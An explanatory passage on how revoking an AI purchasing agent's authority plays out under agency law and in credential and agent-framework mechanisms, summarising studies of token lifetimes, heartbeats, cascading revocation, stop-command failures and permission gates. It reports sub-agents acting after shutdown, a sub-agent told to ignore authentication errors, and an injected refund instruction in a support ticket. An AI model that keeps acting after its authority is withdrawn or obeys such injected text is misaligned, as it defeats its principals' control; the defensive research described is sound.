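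The expiry time also does little to show that the firm vouched for the agent until 10:30, though a supplier might argue that it did by choosing a credential that lasted until then. A principal who grants a power of attorney that expires on December 31 limits how long the power can last, without promising to leave it in force all year. The expiry time does help the firm afterwards, because a supplier that accepted an order at 10:35 on an expired credential would struggle to show that its belief in the agent's authority was reasonable, even though nobody had told it of the revocation.

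The German courts also refuse to apply § 172 when someone has stolen the document, because the principal never handed it over. By analogy, a firm should not be bound when an AI agent whose own credential has been refused uses another it found in a shared folder. In American law, the supplier has a second basis for a claim under § 2.05 of the Restatement. A person who carelessly causes someone else to believe that a transaction is on the person's account can be liable, even without having given any sign of authority. The supplier must show that it changed its position to its detriment, for example by shipping the parts.

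The supplier has a weaker claim on the sub-agent's $8,000 order at 10:20, because the firm had told it only about the main AI agent. If both programs ordered through the same account, the supplier had no way to tell them apart, and its belief that the order was authorized was probably reasonable. If the sub-agent presented a credential that the AI agent had issued, the supplier must connect that credential to something the firm did. Under § 3.15, an agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent. If the firm had paid for earlier sub-agent orders without complaint, those payments would be good evidence of such authority, as the single paid bill was in *Record v. Wagner*.

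### A supplier that does not check

Many credentials come with a status service, where a supplier's software can check whether the credential is still valid. Suppose the firm cancels the credential at 10:00, the service lists it as cancelled a second later, and the supplier accepts an order at 10:05 without checking.

The firm argues that the check would have taken a fraction of a second and cost almost nothing. In *Claflin*, the first appeal court quoted an English judge, Baron Alderson, for the rule that someone who avoids an obvious inquiry has notice of what it would have revealed. A seller whose computer could have had the answer before confirming the order is much harder to excuse than a wholesaler in 1869, who would have had to write to Pennsylvania and wait.

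The supplier can reply that Alderson's rule applies to people who already know something suspicious. Record had no duty to ask Wagner each summer whether the farm manager was still the manager, and an ordinary order from a regular customer is no more suspicious than a request to bale the same hay. The firm, not the supplier, also knew of the change. UNIDROIT's bankruptcy example suggests that principals can't just post every revocation on a server and leave two hundred suppliers to look for it, since official publicity in that example did not bind a regular customer.

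The plaintiffs in *Claflin* made a bolder argument, based on the rule for commercial paper such as promissory notes. Under that rule, a buyer who pays value loses only by acting in bad faith, and suspicious circumstances are not enough. The court refused to extend the rule because judges had developed it for paper that passes from hand to hand somewhat like money. A supplier might revive the argument for AI agents, since many access tokens similarly work for whoever holds them. But an agent's credential is not meant to circulate like that, and a supplier that can use the status service has much less excuse for not asking whether the agent's authority has ended.

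The answer should probably depend on what the firm and the supplier arranged at the start. If the firm told the supplier, when introducing its AI agent, to check the service before accepting an order, a supplier that doesn't check takes the risk, much as the branch's customers do when the second advertisement appears in the same newspaper. If the firm never mentioned the service, a regular supplier should be able to wait for a direct message. Between those cases, the size of the order matters, because skipping the check is easier to defend for a $20 box of screws than for a machine.

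| Rule | When the outsider loses protection | Effect of an unchecked status service |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Third) § 3.11 | When belief in the authority is no longer reasonable | Loses protection if a reasonable supplier would have checked |
| BGB § 173 | On knowing, or carelessly not knowing, that authority has ended | Loses protection if failing to check was careless |
| UNIDROIT art. 2.2.10 | On knowing, or when it ought to have known | Probably depends on how the firm announced the authority |
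| California § 2356(b) | On actual knowledge, or if not in good faith | Keeps protection, unless it avoided checking dishonestly |

A missed check should also count against the supplier only if checking would have helped. In the purchasing example, the manager messaged the AI agent but never cancelled its credentials, which expired at 10:30. A supplier that checked at 10:00:40 would have been told that the credentials were valid. The firm could not fairly blame a supplier for skipping a check that would have given the wrong answer, and a supplier that did check would have an even stronger claim.

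### When the supplier also uses an AI agent

Suppose the supplier's own AI agent accepts the $12,000 order without any employee seeing it. The firm could argue that the supplier had no reasonable belief to protect, because its staff had no belief about this order and software does not have beliefs in the legal sense.

This argument has some force if apparent authority rests on estoppel, because the supplier must then have acted on its belief. But someone at the supplier decided that the system should accept orders from the firm's AI agent because of what the firm had told them, and so relied on the firm in advance for every such order. If apparent authority rests on contract instead, the lack of a human reader on the day matters even less, because a court would mainly ask how a reasonable supplier would have understood the firm's conduct. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already allows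 two programs to make a contract that no human has looked at, and it would be odd if the same automation deprived the supplier of its protection.

The third party is in any case the supplier, not its software. If a program cannot be an agent, as Kleinberger holds, the supplier's AI agent is part of how the supplier does business, and the court should ask whether the supplier's reliance on the whole arrangement was reasonable. It would not be reasonable if the system accepted every order bearing the firm's name without checking the credential.

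The supplier must then accept the drawbacks too. Like § 5.03 of the Restatement, the California Civil Code's *Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2010) treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows and ought to pass on. By analogy, a line such as "my manager has asked me to stop buying" gives the supplier notice as soon as its AI agent receives it, whether or not an employee reads the conversation. This could easily happen, since a buying agent may freely explain its situation to the supplier's agent.

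Outsiders can also talk an AI agent into a deal. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer of a small British business who reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to invent a discount and raise it to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The article generally favours holding businesses to such promises, but concedes that the customer's conduct made this case more straightforward. A supplier is in a similar position to that customer if its selling agent keeps pressing a reluctant buying agent until it orders. The supplier could hardly call its belief in the buying agent's authority reasonable when its own software had worn down that agent's objections.

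### Suppliers who never knew of the firm

Apparent authority cannot help a supplier who did not know that the buyer was acting for anyone. Suppose a provider's purchasing service orders parts for a firm but in the provider's own name, and the supplier believes the provider wants them for itself. Lawyers call the firm an undisclosed principal. The supplier has no belief about the firm's wishes, and the firm has made no statement to it that could support one. If the provider keeps ordering after the firm has revoked its authority, the supplier cannot use § 3.11 against the firm.

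Section 2.06 of the Restatement covers some of the remaining cases. Under its first paragraph, an undisclosed principal is liable if it had notice of the agent's conduct, and that others might act on it to their detriment, but did not take reasonable steps to tell them. The supplier must have changed its position, so the section is closer to estoppel than to contract. The firm would probably be liable if it saw the unauthorised order in its log at 10:05 and let the supplier cut the metal that afternoon, but probably not if the supplier had cut the metal before anyone at the firm had notice of the order.

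Under the second paragraph, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on secret instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would have expected if the principal had been known. *Watteau v. Fenwick*, an English case of the 1890s, illustrates the idea. Humble sold his beerhouse to a brewery but stayed on as manager, with his own name over the door. The brewery forbade him to buy cigars on credit, but he bought them anyway from a seller who thought he owned the beerhouse. The court made the brewery pay because a manager of such a business would usually have the power to buy them.

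It is unclear how far this paragraph covers revocation. A supplier could argue that the firm may not rely on a "stop buying" message, because the message is an instruction that reduces the agent's authority to nothing. The firm could answer that the paragraph concerns limits on a continuing agency, such as the brewery's ban on cigars, and that a revocation ends the agency. The firm's answer seems stronger where the provider was free to keep buying for itself or for other customers, because the supplier got the buyer it thought it had.

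That supplier can usually claim the price from the provider. Under UNIDROIT's rule for undisclosed agency, the contract binds only the agent and the outsider, unless the agent claimed to own the principal's business. This works well enough when the order is in the name of a company with money. If the order is only in the name of a piece of software, the supplier would first have to find out who opened the account.

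## How does a revocation travel through credentials and delegated tasks?

Suppose the manager in the purchasing example had also cancelled both credentials at 10:00:00, instead of leaving them to expire at 10:30. The supplier's system might then have refused both orders, one of them or neither, depending on how it learned of the cancellation.

### Tokens that expire

Many software credentials follow OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. An issuer gives the program an access token, which the program presents with each request. The program may also get a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

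*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two kinds of access token. One is a reference to a record that the issuer keeps, so a service has to check with the issuer each time the token is used. The other is self-contained, and a service can check it without contacting anyone. The issuer can cancel a reference token by changing its own record, but this has no effect on a self-contained token because the service never consults the record.

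A service that checks only the token itself will accept a cancelled one until it expires. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the lifetime of OAuth access tokens as 15 to 60 minutes. The delay can last the token's whole lifetime if the firm cancels it just after the issuer hands it out. With self-contained tokens that expired at 10:30, the supplier would have accepted both the $12,000 and the $8,000 orders.

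A firm can shorten the delay by choosing shorter token lifetimes. If tokens last five minutes, the AI agent has to return to the issuer every five minutes, and the issuer can refuse to renew. The drawback is that an outage of the issuer's server can stop an agent even though nobody has revoked its authority. An agent that had just received a 60-minute token could work through a 20-minute outage, but one with a five-minute token would have to stop when the token expired.

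Renewal is also a reason to add the token's lifetime to the time a revocation takes to spread, as *VERA* does in its formula for acts on stale authority. If the revocation takes a minute to reach the server that renews tokens, the AI agent can get a new token during that minute and use it for its full lifetime.

### Cancelling a token with its issuer

RFC 7009 is OAuth's standard procedure for cancelling a token early. The program that holds the token sends it to the issuer, which checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind people who log out or uninstall an app. A firm revoking an AI agent's authority can't rely on the agent to submit its own token, so it needs a way to withdraw the permission directly at the issuer. The standard allows this but doesn't specify how to do it.

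Under the standard, a revoked token becomes invalid immediately. Lodderstedt and colleagues concede that in practice the revocation may reach some servers before others. They ask implementers to keep this delay short but set no maximum, so a firm that wants to know how long it could last has to ask each service it uses.

A success message from the issuer does not prove that a token has been cancelled, because the issuer sends the same message for a token that was never valid. A firm that submits a garbled token therefore gets a success message while the real token keeps working. If the issuer responds that its service is unavailable, the program must assume that the token still exists, and may try again after a reasonable delay.

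The firm can also leave the AI agent with access by cancelling only one of its tokens. If the firm cancels only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token active, and the agent can use it to get a new access token a second later. Cancelling only the refresh token may leave the existing access token working until it expires, because the standard recommends but does not require that issuers be able to cancel access tokens.

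### Checking a token's status

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines a procedure in which a service sends a token to its issuer to check whether the token is active. The issuer must check for revocation before responding. A service that uses this procedure before every action will refuse a revoked token as soon as the revocation reaches the issuer's own servers.

Asking every time adds traffic and load on the issuer, so Richer lets services cache an answer, meaning keep it for a while and reuse it. A revoked token can then keep working until the service asks again. A service must not reuse an answer after the token expires, so the longest delay is the caching period or the time left before the token expires, whichever is shorter, plus any delay among the issuer's servers.

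Suppose an AI agent takes two actions a minute on a 60-minute token, and the firm cancels the token just after the issuer hands it out. If the service never checks the token's status, the number of actions that can still go through is

2 × 60 = 120

If the service caches each answer for five minutes, and received its last one just before the cancellation, the number is

2 × 5 = 10

These are worst cases. If the cancellation comes at a random moment, the averages are about half as large, at 60 and 5 actions. A one-minute delay among the issuer's servers would raise the second worst case from 10 to 12. The numbers also grow with the number of sub-agents. Deochake describes a coding assistant that has sent out 50 sub-agents to patch a codebase when its operator shuts it down. If each took two actions a minute, up to 6,000 actions could go through without status checks and up to 500 with the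 five-minute cache.

In the purchasing example, a five-minute cache could have let the $12,000 order through at 10:00:40 if the supplier's system had checked the token shortly before 10:00. By 10:20 the cached result would have expired, and a new check would have stopped the $8,000 order. The supplier still wouldn't have learned that the firm had dismissed its software, because under Richer's standard an issuer should say only that a token is inactive, not why.

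A service that cannot reach the issuer must either refuse everyone or accept tokens it has not checked. Deochake writes that status queries "fail open", meaning that services accept tokens when the issuer is unreachable, but a service's designers can choose the opposite. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, rejects every high-consequence action when it cannot get fresh revocation data. A firm could similarly let its purchasing agent compare prices during an outage but not place orders. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* also limits how long a system may cache revocation data and requires it to record which version it used for each decision. In a dispute, that record would help show what information a service had when it accepted an order.

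### Sending the news to services

The issuer can also notify each service of a revocation without waiting to be asked. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body for digital identity standards, approved the final version of its Shared Signals Framework, which covers messages of this kind. An earlier draft (Tulshibagwale, 2023) allows the sender to push each message to the receiver or the receiver to poll for new ones. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers messages that report a revoked session or a changed credential.

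If delivery succeeds, a service stops accepting a revoked credential within the time it takes to deliver and process one message. A service that polls once a minute could be up to a minute late. If a message is lost, a service that relies on these messages alone will accept the credential until it expires. Revocation messages therefore greatly shorten the usual delay, but the worst case for a 60-minute token is still 60 minutes.

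A service that receives no revocation messages cannot tell whether there have been no revocations or the connection has failed. A draft profile from the OpenID Foundation (2024) addresses this by letting the receiver request a test message from the sender. If a service ran this test every minute and stopped accepting credentials whenever the test failed, it would accept a revoked credential for little more than a minute at worst. But it would also turn away legitimate AI agents whenever the connection broke.

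The receiver must also pass the message to every part of its own system, which it did not do in Liu, Yu and Zhang's experiment.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses the same messages on the AI agent's side. It keeps the agent's cryptographic keys in secure hardware and destroys them when the firm's login system sends notice of a revocation. The agent's access tokens work only with those keys, so destroying the keys should disable any tokens it still holds. The message then has to reach one device instead of two hundred suppliers, but a device that is offline will not receive it.

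### Credentials that lapse without renewal

In Deochake's system, a sub-agent's credential stops working unless its parent, the AI agent that created it, keeps renewing it. The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the sub-agent attaches the latest one whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the heartbeat's signature and age using a stored public key and its own clock, without contacting another system. The operator can revoke the sub-agents by stopping the parent.

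The longest time a sub-agent's credential can work after the parent stops is

W ≤ W<sub>max</sub> + Δh + ε

Here W<sub>max</sub> is the maximum age at which a service accepts a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the maximum difference between the parent's and the service's clocks. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds, or 41 if the clocks differ by a second. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings.

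Deochake calls this a 90-fold improvement over OAuth. That is correct for a 60-minute token that no service checks for revocation (3,600 seconds divided by 40), but the improvement over a five-minute status cache is 7.5-fold.

In a test with real AI agents, five workers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini kept making tool calls after Deochake stopped the program in charge of them. With ordinary tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for another 3,555 seconds. At that rate they could have made about 14,000 more calls before the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards, though even 48 would be serious if each call were a purchase.

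The limit doesn't depend on the sub-agent's cooperation. In another test, Deochake gave a sub-agent a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. With only safety filters around the model, the sub-agent made 20 more calls. With heartbeats, the service refused all 10 of its attempts.

The drawback is that legitimate sub-agents also stop if no heartbeats arrive for 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Occasional losses matter much less. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of attempts. A parent can reduce wrongful refusals further by signing some heartbeats in advance, but a sub-agent could keep using those after the parent had stopped. Three extra heartbeats at ten-second intervals could add about 30 seconds to the limit.

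A slow clock or a stolen key can also delay revocation. In Deochake's tests, a service whose clock ran 30 seconds slow accepted a stopped parent's sub-agents for 70 seconds instead of 40. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can produce new heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to tell every service to reject the key, which again depends on the network.

The 40 seconds also start only when the heartbeats stop, and a heartbeat shows that the parent is running, not that the principal still wants the task done. If the manager in the purchasing example had shut down the AI agent at 10:00:00, the sub-agent's credential would have lapsed well before its order at 10:20. But the manager sent a message, and the AI agent merely stopped buying at 10:01:10. If its software kept running and signing heartbeats, the sub-agent's credential would still have been valid at 10:20.

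The table compares the mechanisms for the AI agent that takes two actions a minute on a 60-minute token, with the heartbeat settings above.

| Mechanism | Longest time a revoked credential works | Actions in that time | Effect of a network failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 60 minutes | 120 | Work continues until the tokens expire |
| Status query before every action | The delay among the issuer's servers | Two per minute of delay | Services refuse everyone or accept unchecked tokens |
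| Status query with a five-minute cache | 5 minutes, plus the issuer's delay | 10, plus two per minute of delay | The same choice, once the cached answer is too old |
| Pushed message | Delivery time, or 60 minutes if the message is lost | Up to 120 | Revoked tokens may work until they expire |
| Heartbeats | 40 seconds, plus any clock difference | 1 or 2 | Sub-agents without heartbeats stop within about 40 seconds |

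### Which sub-agents lose their authority

With heartbeats, revoking a parent's authority also stops everything below it. A 2026 draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, likewise includes "real-time cascading revocation" for credentials that people delegate to AI agents. Any cascade needs a rule for where to stop, because an AI agent may work for several others at once.

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent, A, and its maintenance agent, B, both pass orders to a shared ordering agent, C, which uses another agent, D, to book deliveries. The firm then revokes A's permission to use C. If it does this by shutting down every agent below A, including C and D, the maintenance department can't get its parts, even though B still has permission to use C.

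*VERA* gives a rule for this. It treats the agents as points in a graph, G, and each delegation as a link from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of links connects it to the root, which here is the firm. Let reach(G) be the set of agents with such a chain. If the firm withdraws a link e, the agents that should lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

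The backslash means "without", so the set contains the agents that had a chain to the root before the firm removed the link and have none afterwards. When the firm removes A → C, C and D still have a chain through B, so the set is empty and neither should stop.

The table applies the rule to this graph and to a simpler one, and shows how three common shortcuts go wrong.

| Delegations | Withdrawn | Should stop | Shortcut | Result |
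|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm → A, firm → B, A → C, B → C, C → D | A → C | Nobody | Stop everything below the link | C and D stop needlessly |
| Firm → A, A → C, C → D, where D belongs to another company | A → C | C and D | Stop only the firm's own agents | D keeps running |
| The first set again | A → C and B → C | C and D | Work out each link separately and add the results | C and D keep running |

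The mistake in the last row is the easiest to miss. Removing either link alone leaves C with the other, so a program that checks each removal separately stops no agents. The firm has to remove both links before calculating which agents should stop. On randomly generated graphs, *VERA* found that handling links separately left some agents running wrongly in about 21% of cases.

*VERA* also tested the shortcuts on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. Stopping everything below a withdrawn link shut down the shared agent in all 320 cases where it still had authority from elsewhere. Stopping only one organisation's agents wrongly left at least one agent running in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another organisation.

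The researchers designed the workflows, so those counts don't show how often firms run into the problem. Better evidence that sharing is common comes from 47 workflow graphs that the researchers extracted from 28 outside applications. In 31 of those graphs, an agent or step had more than one parent. The researchers could apply the rule to only 18 of the graphs, because the others contained loops.

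The rule assumes that one surviving delegation is enough. If the firm required both departments to approve every order, C should lose its authority as soon as A's link ends, and the firm would need a different formula. *VERA* also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems. Its rule identifies the agents that the firm has to stop, but the law of notice determines whether one of them still had legal authority before it received the revocation.

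An AI agent that is offline during a revocation may also keep a permission it should have lost. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a sub-agent that misses the revocation of the agent above it and later presents its stored permission. Restoring an old copy of an agent can have a similar effect, because the copy may include a permission that has since been revoked. In Zhu and Wang's design, a service checks a central record of each agent's full line of descent before every protected action. The design treats a restored copy as a new agent, which inherits none of its predecessor's permissions.

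### Work that a service has already accepted

Cancelling a credential doesn't recall a request that a service has already accepted. If the supplier's system accepts the $12,000 order at 10:00:40 and the firm cancels the credential at 10:05, the order stays in the supplier's queue. Zhou and Zhang add that a program may retry an operation when it's unclear whether the first attempt succeeded, so an old approval can lead to a second action much later.

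In Zhu and Wang's queue example, a remote worker could still complete a transaction after the controller had seen all the usual signs of a stop. Deleting the worker would be a poor remedy because, in the full example, it also serves a second, independent authority. Leaving it unchanged would be no better, because it could finish the first authority's work while appearing to work for the second.

Zhu and Wang therefore propose a narrower goal, root-scoped quiescence. They want to establish that one withdrawn authority can't cause any new action, while work under other authorities continues. This takes two main steps, a cut and a fence.

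The revocation is a permanent entry in a central record. Each authority has a version number, and the entry retires the current version so that nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The revocation does not affect requests already sent to other services.

Each service that can carry out an action then installs a fence, a check at the last point where the service can still reject the action. The fence rejects any action under the retired version that arrives after the fence is in place. The service issues a receipt for any action it had already accepted. The system must also account for every message between services, because two services can both correctly report empty queues while a message is in transit between them.

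Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, shared work can continue only if it moves to another authority that is valid and sufficient by itself. Under *VERA*'s rule, the ordering agent C keeps running because B still uses it. Zhu and Wang's protocol also allows this, but an order that A had already given C must stop unless B's authority independently covers that order and C's records show the switch to B's authority.

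The protocol ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that the old authority can no longer cause a new action at any of the registered services, and that there is a receipt for every relevant earlier one.
- **Not-Quiescent** means that there is evidence of something still open, such as an unfinished task or a message in transit.
- **Indeterminate** means that the evidence is missing or contradictory.

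If a service doesn't reply, the firm has to treat the matter as unresolved, however long it has waited.

The firm can still lose money when the verdict is Quiescent. Suppose the firm makes the cut at 10:00:00 and the supplier installs its fence at 10:00:50. The $12,000 order at 10:00:40 came before the fence, so it stands, and the supplier issues a receipt. The fence rejects the $8,000 order at 10:20, but the firm still faces a bill for $12,000.

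Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases. The most useful ones compare the outcomes of the same kind of late action under different controls. In each of these, a worker scheduled the action before anyone intervened, confirmed the cancellation, and then attempted the action.

| Control | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | The late action went through in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | The late action went through |
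| Cut and fence | 2 | The fence rejected the late action in both |
| Cut and fence, after a restart or with an outdated process | 2 | The fence rejected the late action in both |

The action was already scheduled in every case compared, so only the fence can explain the rejections. The other cases included missing evidence, which correctly produced an Indeterminate verdict, and the transfer of work to a second authority. All 17 cases came out as the researchers had specified. A separately written checking program agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately falsified.

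The test can't show how often late actions happen in practice, because the researchers chose the cases to exercise particular parts of the protocol. It also can't show that the protocol works with real suppliers, banks or cloud services. Everything ran locally, the "services" were labels in a test program, and the actions were records that moved no money or goods. Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the protocol never wrongly declares an authority quiescent, but the proof assumes that every route to an action passes through a registered service with a working fence. If even one route is missed, the proof doesn't apply.

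The firm therefore needs the outside supplier's cooperation. It can make the cut by itself, but only the supplier can install a fence in its own ordering system. If the supplier takes orders by email and offers no way to check on or block them, the verdict stays Indeterminate.

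## Do stop commands prevent further effects in practice?

Stop commands do not reliably prevent further effects. With several of the software kits developers use to build AI agents, an email or an order can still go out after the software shows the task as stopped. Tests have established this fairly firmly, but nobody has good figures on how often it happens to firms that use AI agents.

The most detailed evidence comes from Khan, who tested six of these kits, or frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, the Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. A framework carries out the actions that a model requests, and most frameworks have controls that let a person pause, cancel or time-limit a run. Khan tested four guarantees that these controls seem to offer:

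- While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, no action happens twice.
- Once the software reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing further takes effect.

An action takes effect when it passes its commit point. Khan inferred the guarantees from the controls' names and documentation, so a framework's developers could reply that they never offered them, but a firm that cancels a run will care more about whether the order went out.

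Khan's main tests used no AI models. Each test ran a tiny workflow of ordinary functions, in which an "action" just added a line to a log. The test then checked whether the line appeared when it should not have. A scripted workflow does the same thing every time, so any failure came from the framework, not from a model misreading an instruction.

### Work that outlives a cancellation or a deadline

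Suppose an AI agent has called a tool that sends orders, and the tool runs on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. When the manager cancels the run, the main program stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread continues and sends the order a second later. Khan calls this a cancellation orphan and produced one in all five Python frameworks. A LlamaIndex user had independently reported the same problem, in which part of a workflow ran to completion after its run had ended.

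Whether a tool keeps running after a stop command depends on how the developer wrote it. Asynchronous code, a style that lets a program pause work at certain points, stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested it. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code kept running, because the language has no way to interrupt such work from outside. The manager presses the same button either way and can't see which kind of tool is running.

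A timeout zombie is an action that goes through after its deadline. Suppose the firm allows ten seconds for an order, but the supplier's site is slow. The software reports a timeout at ten seconds, and the order goes through at twelve. A manager who believes the report may well order again, and the firm owes for two lots of parts.

CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had gone through. OpenAI's kit did not let developers set its built-in time limit on a tool it could not interrupt. That seems sensible, because the developer learns of the problem before any order goes out.

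Khan also tested Temporal, a system that keeps long tasks running through crashes. A tool that regularly contacted Temporal received the cancellation and took no further action, but one that never did so completed its action anyway. Temporal's documentation warns users of this limit by describing cancellation as cooperative.

### Actions during an approval pause

An action can also go through while the software is waiting for a person to decide. Suppose an AI agent handling a complaint plans to issue a refund and close the customer's account, and the framework starts both steps together. The refund needs a manager's approval, but the framework pauses only that step, so the account closes while the manager is still reading the request. If the manager then rejects the whole plan, the account is already closed. Khan calls this a sibling leak.

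All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action had this leak. The table gives the results for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel action goes through during an approval pause, too late to reject | LangGraph (both versions), LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | Not applicable to CrewAI, which asks only afterwards |
| An action happens twice after a pause | LangGraph (both versions) | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
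| A worker thread acts after a cancellation | LangGraph (Python), LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrewAI | Nowhere that Khan tested it |
| Asynchronous code acts after a cancellation | LangGraph (JavaScript) | LangGraph (Python), Microsoft, OpenAI |
| An action goes through after a reported timeout | LangGraph (both versions), Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI, and CrewAI only because it reports the timeout late |

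LangGraph repeats actions because it reruns the paused step from the beginning after an approval. If the step sent an email before asking for approval, the email goes out a second time. The three frameworks that avoided this problem save the work they have already completed.

The approval leak is a failure only if the manager meant the decision to cover the whole plan. If only the refund needed approval, the agent still had permission to close the account. The cancellation results are better evidence about revocation, because someone who cancels a run normally wants all of it to stop. Khan, however, ranks the approval leak as more serious.

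To test whether the leak occurred beyond a few hand-built examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval step and one to three actions. LangGraph runs workflows in rounds, starting all the steps in a round together. All 577 actions that shared a round with the approval step were carried out during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in a later round were, nor were any of the 363 that depended on the approval step.

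A pause in LangGraph takes effect in the next round. A faster manager could not have prevented the leaks, because the actions finished before the software was ready to receive a decision. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination about half a second before the scripted rejection. The result of 577 out of 577 reflects how LangGraph schedules work and doesn't measure how many firms have workflows like this.

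### How often models trigger the approval leak

The leak can occur only when a model requests a risky action together with something else in the same turn. Khan gave five models ten invented tasks, 100 times each. Of the runs in which a model requested the risky action, GPT-4o combined it with a harmless lookup in 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rate depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o combined the two in 75 of 100 attempts at one cleanup task. Both models are now well behind the newest ones, which may behave differently.

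Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and used three tasks especially likely to cause leaks. In 215 of 1,200 live runs, an action went through during the pause.

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Every time a model produced the triggering combination, the action went through. Khan's workflow made this almost automatic by putting the approval request on one branch and the risky action on another. The overall rate of 18% shows that real models can set off the failure without an attacker. But it comes from three tasks that Khan chose because they cause leaks, so it would be a poor estimate of the rate in a typical firm.

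The models rarely triggered it on more ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 turns, a model requested at least one action of the kind that would need approval, but it never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time.

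GPT-4o did request two or more consequential actions at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, which is arguably worse, since holding one action does not hold the others. When Khan gave it jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and telling the team, it requested both together in all 500 runs. A firm could therefore see the leak often if its AI agent ships software and announces it, but may never see it if the agent changes one booking at a time.

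An attacker can also cause the combination deliberately. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7.

Khan found 13 public reports of related failures in the frameworks' issue trackers. Six concerned repeated actions, five concerned several approval requests at once, and two concerned work that continued after a cancellation. None of the five approval reports describes an action that went through while the user was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes entirely from tests. The other eight reports confirm that ordinary users encounter repeated actions and work that continues after a cancellation. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counted the runs that went well and some users will never have noticed a late action after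 the software showed the run as stopped.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before a tool performs it. It holds an action that needs approval until a person decides, and permanently refuses one that the person rejects. It also refuses a second copy of an action it has already released, and any new action from a cancelled run. Under this last rule, which works much like the fence in Zhu and Wang's root-scoped quiescence, an orphaned thread can keep computing but can't get its order released.

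When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 live runs through the gate, none leaked. In 20 customer-service episodes, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a thousandth of a second to each. So the gate doesn't prevent leaks by blocking everything, though 20 episodes is a small sample.

The gate works only if every tool that can affect the outside world goes through it, which security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, the gate cannot stop it. Khan's stronger versions use the operating system to block all network connections except the one to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly. Actions that don't use the network, such as changing a shared file, need further controls.

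In the purchasing example, a gate would have helped only if the manager had used it. Cancelling the run through the gate at 10:00:00 would have stopped the $12,000 order at 10:00:40. It would also have stopped the $8,000 order if the sub-agent's purchases had gone through the gate as part of the same run. The message the manager actually sent would still have waited in the AI agent's queue, and the gate would have released both orders.

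### Permissions that end with a subtask

An AI agent may also keep a permission after the work that justified it is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes this problem in coding agents, which often have broad access for a whole task even though they need a particular file for only part of it. Under agency law, a human agent's authority to do a single act ends once the act is done, but software needs something to enforce that rule.

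Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, sits between the agent and its tools. In the main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests, then requests a second file, which the written rules for the task allow it to use temporarily. PORTICO issues handles, credentials for particular uses of particular files. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handles and rejects any later attempt to use them. The model may still have the file's name in its context, but it can no longer read or change the file.

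To determine whether a subtask is over, PORTICO relies on events that the agent can't fake by writing a sentence, such as the result of a test that PORTICO launched or a revocation from an authenticated person. The agent's own statement that the subtask is over is not accepted as evidence.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the tasks and made the same decisions until the subtask ended. After that, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while the comparison system allowed all 10. In a separate check of six forbidden changes attempted under old permissions, PORTICO allowed none and the comparison system allowed all six.

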